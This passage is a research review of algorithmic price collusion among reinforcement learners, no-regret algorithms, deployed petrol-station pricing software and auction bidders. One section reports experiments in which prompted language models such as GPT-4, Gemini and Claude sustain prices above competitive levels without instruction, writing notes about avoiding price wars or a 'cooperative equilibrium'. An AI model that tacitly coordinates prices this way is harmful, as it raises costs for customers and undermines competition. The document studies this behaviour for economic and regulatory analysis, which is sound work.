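Optimistic starting values make a firm try every price, but only for a limited time. In the market studied by Asker and colleagues, the estimate for a price that sells nothing takes about 15 trials to fall from 15 to below 3. Working through 100 prices at that rate takes about 1,500 periods, and one run they describe in detail settled in period 1,645. The rival is also trying out prices during this time, so each estimate depends on what the rival happened to be charging. Once both firms land on a price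 whose shared profit exceeds all their other estimates, they stop exploring permanently. Calvano and colleagues note that a standard textbook warns against optimistic starting values in changing environments.

Asker and colleagues found that random experiments reduced collusion but did not remove it. They let firms experiment for 10,000 periods, with a probability that declined over time, and then let prices settle. The median price was 8.03 with the fewest experiments and 4.15 with the most, when firms were still choosing at random 40% of the time at the end of the 10,000 periods.

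The amount of testing may explain part of the disagreement. By the formulas in the two papers, even the firms that experimented most in Asker and colleagues' study tried each price at random only about 44 times. Calvano and colleagues' firms did so about 167 times, and they also started from neutral estimates.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) found that algorithms operating competing batteries quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive. They similarly argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy, and they suggest that a regulator could intervene during the learning process.

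In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) show theoretically how exploration affects cooperation between two memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. If the learners explore at a constant rate forever, they do not end up cooperating. If exploration fades too quickly after both have come to rate cooperation above defection, they never learn to defect, because they stop collecting the evidence that would reverse that ranking. Chica and colleagues rely on the same effect in their lock-in theorem.

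Abada and colleagues also simulated firms that choose quantities and remember the last period, so they could punish each other. Exploration declined to a final rate of 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and firms that explored more thoroughly cooperated less. This suggests that too little exploration can contribute to high prices even when punishment is possible.

Constant exploration doesn't always prevent cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners explored 10% of the time throughout and still cooperated through coupling. The proof by Abada and colleagues uses a mean-field approximation and assumes certain conditions on the learning rates, so it may not cover that case.

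Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, disputes the finding that firms without memory price competitively. In a replication of Calvano and colleagues' 2020 market, Lambin found that these firms also set high prices. Firms form their first estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, and the resulting errors persist. When the firms then reduce their exploration at the same time, each can miss a profitable price cut. If Lambin's finding is right, the high prices in that market do not require threats.

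### Would a seller choose such an algorithm?

A seller choosing its own software might avoid an algorithm that overlooks profitable price cuts, or prefer it for the high prices it produces. In the market without memory or patience, Asker and colleagues found that choosing own-action updates never made a firm worse off. If its rival used counterfactual updates, prices were competitive whichever type the firm chose. If its rival used own-action updates, both firms earned more when the firm used them too.

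Abada and colleagues found the opposite when sellers could switch from Q-learning to an actor-critic algorithm built on neural networks. The actor-critic algorithm consistently earned more than Q-learning, so a seller would gain by switching, and the high prices would disappear once both had switched.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) had each designer choose a Q-learning algorithm's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor from 1,000 combinations, and they simulated all one million pairings. The firms chose among seven prices for 40,000 periods. Profits counted from the first period, so a designer had to weigh the profit lost to experimenting against the benefit of what the algorithm learned.

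Neither designer had reason to change settings in only one pair of choices. In that pair, both designers picked a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.278, so their firms chose prices at random in more than a quarter of periods. Prices were erratic and on average only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require designers to coordinate their settings. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the main simulation tested, because designers could choose only constant exploration rates, not ones that decline over time.

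### What low regret guarantees

A learner can also be judged by whether its record meets some standard, regardless of how it works internally. One measure of that record is external regret, which is the profit the learner would have earned from the best single fixed action in hindsight, minus the profit it actually earned.

In the two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market, each firm charges either 1.925 or 1.473. If a firm and its rival both charge the high price in six periods and the low price in four, the firm earns 6 × 0.338 + 4 × 0.223 = 2.92. If it had always charged the low price against the same rival prices, it would have earned 6 × 0.368 + 4 × 0.223 = 3.10. The difference of 0.18 is its external regret. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per period shrinks to zero over time, however its rivals behave.

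With only these two prices, low regret rules out cooperation. The low price always earns at least 0.03 more than the high one, so a firm that keeps charging the high price in a fixed share of periods accumulates regret. With a longer list of prices, firms can cooperate and still have low regret, because no single price is best in every period.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, use this loophole to prove that some no-regret learners can sustain arbitrarily high prices. Their example has logit demand, no production costs and customers who always buy from one of the two firms. The static Nash price is 2. Following their construction, suppose both firms charge 10 in ten out of eleven periods and 100 in the other. They split the customers equally in every period, so each firm earns 5 in each of the ten periods and 50 in the other, an average of 9.09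 per period.

| A firm's prices, if its rival keeps to the pattern | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Follow the pattern | 9.09 |
| Always charge about 8 | 7.1 |
| Always charge about 95 | 8.6 |

Neither firm could earn more by charging a fixed price than by following the pattern. A price of 8 wins most customers but misses the large profit available at 100, while a price of 95 sells almost nothing in the other ten periods. Neither firm therefore has external regret, although both charge at least five times the competitive price.

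Internal regret, or swap regret, is a stricter standard that detects the missed opportunity. It measures how much a firm could have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. Charging 8 only in the periods when it charged 10 would have raised the firm's profit in those periods from 5 to about 7.

This proves that such learners exist, but the best-known no-regret algorithms behave differently. Nisan and Zerah simulated two of them for a million periods in Calvano and colleagues' market. Multiplicative weights chooses a price with higher probability the more that price would have earned so far. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to the total each price would have earned and chooses the price with the highest result. Both algorithms converged to the static Nash equilibrium.

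### Learners that avoid dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah identify a property, domination avoidance, that rules out high prices. They call an action δ-dominated if some single alternative would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the periods so far. With δ = 1%, for example, the alternative must have been better in at least 99% of periods. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any small ε, there is some δ above zero such that, in the long run, it plays δ-dominated actions at most a share ε of the time, whatever its rivals do.

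The paper's main theorem covers any finite game in which every player is domination-avoiding. It concerns a process that removes each action for which some other action always earns more, then repeats with the remaining actions until no more can be removed. The share of time the players spend on the removed actions approaches zero. In a prisoner's dilemma, this process removes cooperation in the first step, so all such learners end up defecting.

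For pricing, the theorem requires two domination-avoiding firms with equal costs and logit demand. They must choose from a finite list of prices that spans the Nash price, with neighbouring prices at most ε apart. The firms abandon very high prices first, because some lower price always earns more. Once both have done so, the next-highest prices become dominated too, and a similar process removes prices that are too low. In the long run, the firms spend almost all their time within 2ε of the Nash price. For Calvano and colleagues' list, the upper end of that range is about 1.55, much closer to the Nash price than to the monopoly price.

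Both algorithms from the simulations are domination-avoiding, and so is every algorithm that eliminates internal regret. Memory alone doesn't remove the guarantee, since a firm that runs a separate copy of such an algorithm for each pair of past prices is still domination-avoiding.

Nisan and Zerah attribute Q-learning's escape to patience, which lets a firm give up profit today to avoid a price war later. Asker and colleagues' memoryless firms had no such reason to give up profit, yet they also fail the test, because they had stopped checking whether a lower price would earn more. At a price of 8.34, each firm earned 3.17 per period, while a firm that charged one price step less would have earned 6.24 each period.

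Algorithms that see only their own profit need not collude. Exp3, a no-regret algorithm, learns only from the action it takes, but it gives extra weight to results from actions it rarely tries. Nisan and Zerah show that a standard long-run version of Exp3 is domination-avoiding, and Abada and colleagues found that apparent collusion disappeared when they used Exp3. Collusion depends on whether the algorithm keeps testing the alternatives and corrects for how rarely it tries them.

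### High prices when one seller commits

The guarantee also depends on both firms learning in this way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where one seller runs a no-regret algorithm and the other then commits to a pricing policy. The sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, total sales are fixed, and the highest possible price is 1. Competitive prices are close to zero if the allowed prices are spaced closely enough.

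Suppose the committed seller draws a new price at random between 0 and 1 every period, regardless of what its rival does. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. It therefore learns to charge 1/2 and earns an average of 1/4. The committed seller makes the sale whenever its own price is below 1/2, and earns an average of 1/8. Customers pay an average of 3/8, and neither seller has threatened the other.

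Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the committed seller earns at least as much as it would from random pricing, both sellers get at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however closely spaced the available prices are. The proven fraction is only about 1% for the committed seller, but their calculations give a much larger effect. The best fixed mixture of prices earns each seller about 0.37 and makes the average price about 0.74. On a list of 100 prices, this mixture gives the learner nearly the same profit at every price from 0.36 to 0.98, with slightly more at 0.98.

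If the learner's algorithm eliminates swap regret, this pair of algorithms is an approximate equilibrium, because neither seller could gain more than a vanishing amount per period by switching to any other algorithm. This challenges the view that high prices must come from either threats or a failure to optimize. The learner's adaptation still has some deterrent effect, though, because the learner would soon undercut a committed seller that moved to one low price.

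The committed seller never learns, so this is not a case of two independent learners cooperating. When both sellers in this market use mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose actions that have done poorly on average so far, prices become competitive. The proof's bound on how long this takes is too large to be useful, exceeding 10^78 periods with 20 prices, but simulated no-regret learners in Calvano and colleagues' market reached competitive prices within a million periods.

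### Strength of the evidence

| Feature | Effect on prices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Own-action instead of counterfactual updates | Raises them | Strong: large effects in simulations, and a proof for learners that ignore the future |
| Assuming that demand slopes down | Lowers them | Moderate: one research group, with a smaller effect under logit demand |
| Patience combined with memory | Raises them | Strong: simulations by several groups, with both kinds of update |
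| Optimistic starting values | Raises them | Fairly strong: two groups found high prices without memory or patience |
| More thorough random exploration | Usually lowers them | Moderate: simulations in several markets, but coupling can survive constant exploration |
| Designers tuning for profit during learning | Lowers them | Limited: one simulated market with constant exploration rates |
| No external regret | Not enough to prevent high prices | Strong: a proof by construction, though common algorithms priced competitively |
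| Domination avoidance by both firms | Removes high prices | Strong in theory: a proof for two similar firms, with no useful time limit |
| A no-regret learner facing a committed seller | Raises them | Strong in theory: a proof of a small effect, and calculations showing a large one |

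## Do neural networks, language models and deployed pricing software also collude?

Most of the pricing results so far come from agents that store value estimates in a table and learn too slowly for most real sellers. Neural networks learn faster and can choose from a continuous range of prices. A firm can also let a general-purpose language model set its prices without training anything.

### Faster learning with neural networks

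In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick put two soft actor-critic agents in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market. Soft actor-critic uses neural networks and maximizes average profit while keeping some randomness in its prices. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, which speeds up learning. The agents learned independently, sharing no parameters and observing only market prices and their own profits.

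Training took 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly price changes, instead of about a million. Profits first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. Over 100 runs, the profit gain ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.30, compared with 0.85 for the original Q-learners. Two firms pricing at random would have a profit gain of about 0.40, so these profits alone are weak evidence of cooperation.

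Frick therefore froze the agents and forced each in turn to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut lost money in 36% of cases. But 41% of cuts already lost money after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price. Near that price, even the best one-period cut gains almost nothing, so a slight reaction from the rival can turn it into a loss.

The price paths are better evidence of punishment. In the runs that passed the test at the end of training, the rival lowered its price after the cut, and the two firms then gradually raised their prices again by matching each other at slightly higher prices. Of the unprofitable cuts, 83% remained unprofitable when they lasted five periods. Some pairs therefore seem to collude in the strict sense, at least when tested with simple price cuts. A more elaborate plan might still be profitable, as it was against Moraes and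 De Losso's Q-learners.

### Where PPO lands

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) ran several algorithms 50 times each in each of three markets. They called a run competitive if the firms' average price index was below 0.05 and collusive if it was higher, provided that the two prices were close together. In the logit market, PPO with continuous prices was competitive in 76% of runs, PPO with a list of 15 prices in 40%, deep Q-learning in 38%, soft actor-critic in 12% and tabular Q-learning in none.

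The cutoff of 0.05 makes collusion look more common than it is. On Calvano and colleagues' price list, the first price above the Nash price already has a price index of 0.07. In another of the three markets, two firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make and choose among 15 prices from 0 to 1. If both charge the lowest positive price, 0.071, neither can gain by changing its price, yet the price index is 0.14. PPO with listed prices "colluded" in all 50 runs in that market, which may mean only that the firms settled one step above cost.

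*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) reports profit gains, which avoid the cutoff problem. The table adds results from two other studies. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) uses its own collusion index, on which higher values also mean less competition.

| Study | Market | PPO | Deep Q-learning | Tabular Q-learning |
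|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Logit demand | about 0 | about 0.1 | about 0.6 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Identical products | about 0 | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Identical products, limited capacity | about 0.34 | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |
| *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* | Limited stock, fixed selling season | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not reported |
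| Frick | Logit demand | above 0.80 | Not reported | Not reported |

PPO's prices therefore range from fully competitive to nearly monopolistic, even within the logit market. Deng and colleagues suggest that PPO sets low prices because it keeps exploring and changes its policy gradually, while deep Q-learning breaks up collusive patterns by training on randomly chosen past experiences. They didn't test these explanations by changing one feature at a time, and both are hard to reconcile with the results of the other two studies.

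Frick mentions the PPO result only in a footnote. The agents' profit gain passed 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, but they priced high whatever their rival did. Either firm could have profited by undercutting, so this was not collusion in the strict sense. A policy-gradient learner should eventually learn to undercut, but the runs may have been too short for that.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a newcomer could exploit established sellers. They trained Q-learners together for a million periods, froze one, and let a new PPO or deep Q-learning agent learn against it. The frozen seller kept its price at about 1.75 to 1.80, while the newcomer settled near 1.60. By the logit formula, a seller charging 1.60 against a rival at 1.80 earns 0.363 per period, more than the 0.337 each would earn at the monopoly price. The rival earns 0.218, slightly less than the Nash profit. So the frozen sellers'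 strategies didn't deter a patient newcomer from undercutting them.

### Traders who remember

When two traders are each selling a large holding of the same asset, every sale pushes the price down for both, so each wants to sell before the other. Suppose each has 10 lots to sell, some in the morning and the rest in the afternoon. Each lot sold lowers the seller's own price in that session by $2, and each lot sold in the morning also lowers the afternoon price for both traders by $1. If both sell 5 lots in each session, these price falls cost each trader $150. If one sells 6 in the morning instead, that trader loses $148 and the other loses $155. If both sell 6 in the morning, each loses $152, which is more than if both had sold 5.

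In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of deep Q-learners on a longer version of this game. The competitive benchmark is the Nash schedule, in which both traders sell early, and the cooperative benchmark is to sell at an even pace. Agents that could see the current price stayed close to the Nash schedule. When they could also see recent prices and their own past trades, their costs fell below the Nash level much more often and stayed there longer, though they never reached the cooperative benchmark.

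Some agents had to fix their whole schedule in advance, so they could not react to anything. Their results could sometimes also look better than the competitive outcome, which Koulouris and Campajola attribute to the limited information these agents received. Memory seems to matter most for stable cooperation, as it did for Calvano and colleagues' sellers. Here too, memory affects learning as well as incentives, so threats may not be the cause of the cooperation. The traders appear to be independent learners.

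### Electricity and the limits of the grid

Power stations also compete repeatedly, but an electricity grid can give one of them market power without any cooperation. Suppose a town needs 10 units of power and its only line to the rest of the grid can carry 6. The local power station will sell at least 4 units at any price up to the legal cap.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generators that learned how far above cost to bid. They varied demand, cost differences and whether the grid had line limits, which gave 18 markets. Markups over a benchmark in which everybody bids at cost were modest without line limits and much higher with them. That benchmark cannot separate collusion from ordinary market power, so they picked three suspicious markets, all with line limits, for three tests:

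- They forced one generator to bid for the highest immediate profit and watched whether the others punished it and then returned to their earlier bids.
- They retrained the agents with little memory and almost no concern for the future, which should make collusion harder.
- They let the generators take turns making best replies, to see whether deviating paid at first and then left them worse off.

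Seredyński and Tsaousoglou report that two markets with low demand passed all three tests. The third market, which had medium demand, failed all three, so its high prices probably came from the grid.

The second test gave a mixed result even in the two markets that passed. Without memory or patience, the agents stopped punishing deviations, but their bids didn't systematically fall, so punishment can't have been the main reason for the high bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that the grid's limits partly explain the high bids, and count the disappearance of punishment as evidence of collusion.

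Each of these generators bids based on its own history, but during training its critic could use information about the whole market, so they aren't independent learners in the sense used here. The study is therefore weak evidence about what generators would learn from their own observations alone.

### Language models as sellers

A language model that sets prices from a prompt doesn't update its weights while the market runs. Each period, a program sends the model a goal, a record of past prices and profits, and often notes the model wrote earlier, and the model replies with a price. It can adapt only through that text. It has also already trained on material about competition and price wars, while a Q-learner starts with only initial estimates. A prompted seller is therefore not an independent learner, and its high prices may come from its earlier training rather than from anything that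 happened in the market.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish and colleagues, started this line of work using GPT-4. As Lee (2026) describes the design in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, two GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 periods in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each was instructed to maximize long-run profit and had a window of recent history and its own short notes. The sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and the sellers' written plans often included the aim of avoiding price wars.

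Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether such prices survive when the sellers differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition and at most 1,000 periods per run. Two sellers whose prompts gave them a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, a price index of 0.73. Two sellers given a discount factor of zero settled at the Nash price of 1.47.

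When a patient seller faced an impatient one, with a discount factor of zero, the average price was 1.62, an index of 0.32. Threats of punishment can't explain this, since future losses carry no weight for the impatient seller. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60, although the most profitable reply to 1.65 was about 1.55. The impatient seller was probably following its rival's price to some extent instead of maximizing its own profit.

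Hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient sellers lowered the index to 0.23. A theory of threats predicts this drop, because a seller can't punish a price cut it can't see. But copying could also explain the result, since hiding the rival's prices prevents that too. When the model competed against a Q-learner that was still learning, the market never settled, and prices stayed about 8% above the Nash level. A smaller model made much less difference, with an average price of 1.78.

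Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers. They reported prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured every percentage against the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, but the Nash price falls as sellers enter, so the figures for three or more sellers understate how far prices were above the competitive level. The next table shows the benchmarks for each market, recalculated from the demand formula.

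| Sellers | Average price | Static Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price. With five, prices never settled, but even the average of the lowest price in the last period, which is the figure given for five sellers, was 15% above the Nash price. Competition was still stronger with more than three sellers, though the original percentages overstate the increase.

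### Markets with several language models

Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which models ran them, using cheap models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. Lee prompted the models to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or revealing the demand formula. The table covers the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of them.

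| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
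| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

A low profit gain doesn't necessarily mean that sellers are competing. In the GPT markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that many customers bought nothing, and the sellers earned little as a result.

Much of the price difference between models was there from the first period. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped changing them. Final prices therefore depended heavily on opening prices, which helps explain why markets with Gemini sellers often ended up high.

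In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00 throughout. Each seller earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the Nash profit. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned 0.487 if the others had stayed at 3.00, yet the sellers described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

The settled high prices don't look like strict collusion either. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by undercutting to 1.50. After period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the period after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Some of those undercuts were as small as one cent. The sellers might have reacted more strongly to larger ones, but Lee didn't test this by forcing a seller to make a large cut.

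Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Markets with one seller of each model had the largest drop from the single-model markets, but in Lee's main test, none of the seven mixtures had a statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons. The presence of GPT had a much stronger effect on whether prices settled. They settled in 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers and in 102 of 120 runs without them.

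The sellers that kept prices high often earned less than the other sellers in their market. When two Gemini sellers shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 0.87. A regulator who looked for the most profitable seller would therefore often miss the one keeping prices high.

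It isn't clear whether telling a model not to collude helps. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, while Lee cites a 2026 experiment with quantity-setting models in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it but outside enforcement did.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from deployed software is much scarcer. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it or when, so the researchers looked for possible signs of adoption. These were sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour that software would probably affect, such as a station starting to change its price far more often. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software became widely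 available.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might adopt software when it expects its margins to change anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters as an instrument, which is something that affects whether a station adopts but shouldn't otherwise affect its margins. A headquarters decision makes adoption more likely at many stations at once, regardless of local conditions. The method would fail if brands that adopted software changed something else at the same time that raised margins.

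Adopting pricing software raised margins only at gas stations with local competitors. Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. Frick puts the increase at almost a third and says it took a couple of years to develop. Clark and Ershov conclude in a summary of the work that adoption may have softened competition.

Stations without competitors did not gain, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the software had merely become better at judging what drivers would pay. That improvement should have helped those stations too. Where two stations competed, they gained only if both adopted the software, which also suggests that the two programs affected each other.

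That effect could still have several causes. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or their estimates might have drifted together through coupling. They might also follow fixed rules, such as matching a rival quickly, that make undercutting pointless without any learning. Margins that rise over two years would fit either gradual learning or managers slowly adjusting the software's settings.

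Researchers would need the programs' code to separate these causes, or a way to force one station to cut its price while everything else stayed the same. The data contain only the stations' prices, so they don't show whether the programs learned at all, let alone whether they were independent learners, each learning only from its own station's profits.

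## Why do learning bidders bid low in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones?

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A second-price auction differs only in that the winner pays the second-highest bid, so an auctioneer can switch between the two and keep the same bidders. Bidders all gain if they all bid low, just as sellers all gain if they all charge high prices, but each bidder can gain more by outbidding the rest.

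In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two independent Q-learners compete for an object worth 1 to each of them. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with ties broken at random. In the second-price auction, the winner pays its rival's bid, which is always below 1, so winning is always profitable and the only static Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. The first-price auction has two equilibria, one where both bid 0.95 and one where both bid 0.90. At 0.90 each earns 0.05 on average, and a bidder that moved up to 0.95 would win every time but still earn only 0.05. Competitive bidders should therefore generate almost the same revenue in either format.

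The theory of repeated games doesn't predict much difference either. Grim trigger can hold both bids at 0.05 if the discount factor is at least 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price one. These Q-learners also had no memory, so they couldn't have played grim trigger.

### Low bids in one format only

Each bidder kept 19 estimates, one for each possible bid, and used own-action updates with a discount factor of 0.99. The starting estimates were optimistic. At first, the bidders also bid at random in 2.5% of auctions, and this rate fell towards zero over time. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with 1,000,000 auctions per run.

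Second-price bidders ended at 0.95. First-price bidders ended at widely varying bids that averaged 0.24.

Bidders might stay at low bids only because they stop experimenting, so Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran 100 million auctions with a constant exploration rate of 0.1%. The second-price bidders still bid 0.95 most of the time. The first-price bidders kept moving among several low bids.

Suppose both bidders bid 0.20, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. The table shows what one of them would earn by changing its bid.

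| New bid | First-price profit | Second-price profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first-price auction, only bids between 0.20 and 0.60 are an improvement. In the second-price auction, every higher bid doubles the bidder's profit.

### Four possible explanations

Banchio and Skrzypacz considered four reasons for the difference and designed an experiment for each.

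Bidding 0.95 in the second-price auction is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid whatever the rival does. But this does not seem to explain why Q-learners bid competitively there. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested the explanation by making the winner pay a weighted average of its own bid and the losing bid. Any weight on the winner's own bid removes the dominant strategy, so if dominance were the cause, low bids should have appeared as soon as that weight rose above zero. Instead, bidders stayed competitive when the weight was small, and low bids gradually became more common as it grew.

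Profitable experiments are also rarer in the first-price auction. When both bidders bid 0.20, seven higher bids would raise a bidder's profit in the first-price auction, compared with 15 in the second-price auction. To remove this difference, Banchio and Skrzypacz let bidders experiment only one step above or below their preferred bid, so that one of the two possible experiments was profitable in either format. The results hardly changed.

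When both bidders started with a preference for 0.40 and experimented enough to move away from it, second-price bidders climbed back to the competitive level, while first-price bidders stayed low, though not always at 0.40. This suggests that difficulty finding low bids doesn't fully explain why second-price bidders bid competitively.

The best-supported explanation is that a bidder that outbids its rival then learns to lower its bid in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. Suppose bidder A moves from 0.20 to 0.50 and starts winning every auction. Bidder B now earns nothing at 0.20 and tries other bids. In the first-price auction, A earns 0.50 but would earn 0.75 by bidding 0.25, so it gradually learns to bid just one step above B. When B next matches A's bid, that bid is likely to be low. In the second-price auction, A earns 0.80 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95, so it has no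 reason to lower its bid, and B has to raise its own bid to A's level before it can win again.

To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial downward push in both formats by having bidders sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the highest. Low bids then appeared in the second-price auction too. This shows that such a push is enough to produce low bids, but not that it causes them in an ordinary first-price auction. The auctions with weighted payments also fit this explanation, because a winner gains more from lowering its bid when that bid counts for more of the price.

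### How the bids rise and fall

If A and B meet at 0.25, each wins half the auctions and earns 0.375 on average. Because A uses own-action updates, its estimate for 0.20 still dates from when both bid 0.20 and earned 0.40 on average. Once A's estimate for 0.25 falls below its estimate for 0.20, A returns to 0.20. B's estimate for 0.20 fell while B was losing at that bid, but it stopped falling once another bid had a higher estimate and B switched, so B may soon return to 0.20 too. Then one of them learns again that outbidding the other is profitable, and the cycle restarts.

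This is a form of coupling rather than collusion in the strict sense, because if B stopped learning and kept bidding 0.20, A would learn to bid 0.25 and stay there.

The bidders would earn most if both bid 0.05, but they rarely settled on it. During early random play, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so both bidders soon learn to rate it poorly. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by adding bids from −0.30 to 0, which could never win. A bid of 0.05 was then profitable almost 30% of the time against a random rival, and the bidders settled on the lowest winning bids more often.

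### Changing the reserve price, the number of bidders and their values

A reserve price, the lowest bid an auctioneer will accept, has a similar effect to those extra bids. With a reserve of 0.20, bids below it can't win, which makes the lowest valid bids look better during early random play. First-price bids therefore kept almost the same distribution as before, cut off at 0.20, rather than all rising by 0.20. The auctioneer gained mainly from bidders that would otherwise have bid less than the reserve.

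A third bidder made low bids in first-price auctions less common, and some runs ended at 0.95. When Banchio and Skrzypacz raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, no runs ended at 0.95, but the average bid was still higher than with two bidders.

They also added a bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1. If the two learners both bid b, they beat this outsider with probability b and earn b(1 − b) between them, so their best joint bid is 0.50. Most first-price learners ended higher, at 0.60 or 0.65.

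Bids in first-price auctions also stayed low when the object was worth 1 to one bidder and 0.83 to the other. In second-price auctions with these values, bids were concentrated around 0.83, as theory predicts.

### Revealing the minimum bid to win

When Google switched its Ad Manager display auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. With two bidders, this is the rival's bid, which is all a bidder needs to update its estimates of what other bids would have earned.

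In 500 simulated first-price runs with this feedback, bids rose close to the competitive level. Suppose both bidders have moved from 0.20 to 0.25. They can now see that 0.20 would have earned nothing, so their estimates for it fall and they don't go back. They can also see that 0.30 would have earned 0.70 instead of 0.375. Each therefore keeps outbidding the other by one step until their bids approach 0.95. The bidders' experiments sometimes bring both bids down again, but the bids soon start rising again.

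The feedback restores competition only if bidders use it to correct their estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn in *Market Design for AI Algorithms* (2022) that bidders with memory could use the feedback to detect and punish a rival that bids too high.

### Does the result hold for other learners and values?

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, Rawat (2025) ran three experiments of 500 trials each, with settings drawn at random. Each trial had two, four or six bidders and lasted up to 100,000 auctions. Revenue was lower in first-price auctions than in second-price ones in all three experiments.

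| Bidders | Value of the object | First-price minus second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Always 1 | −0.09 |
| Q-learners | Changes every auction and can depend on rivals' information | −0.12 |
| Bandit algorithms | Changes every auction and can depend on rivals' information | −0.21 |

Rawat calls values that depend partly on rivals' information affiliated. How strongly they depended on it made no significant difference to the revenue gap.

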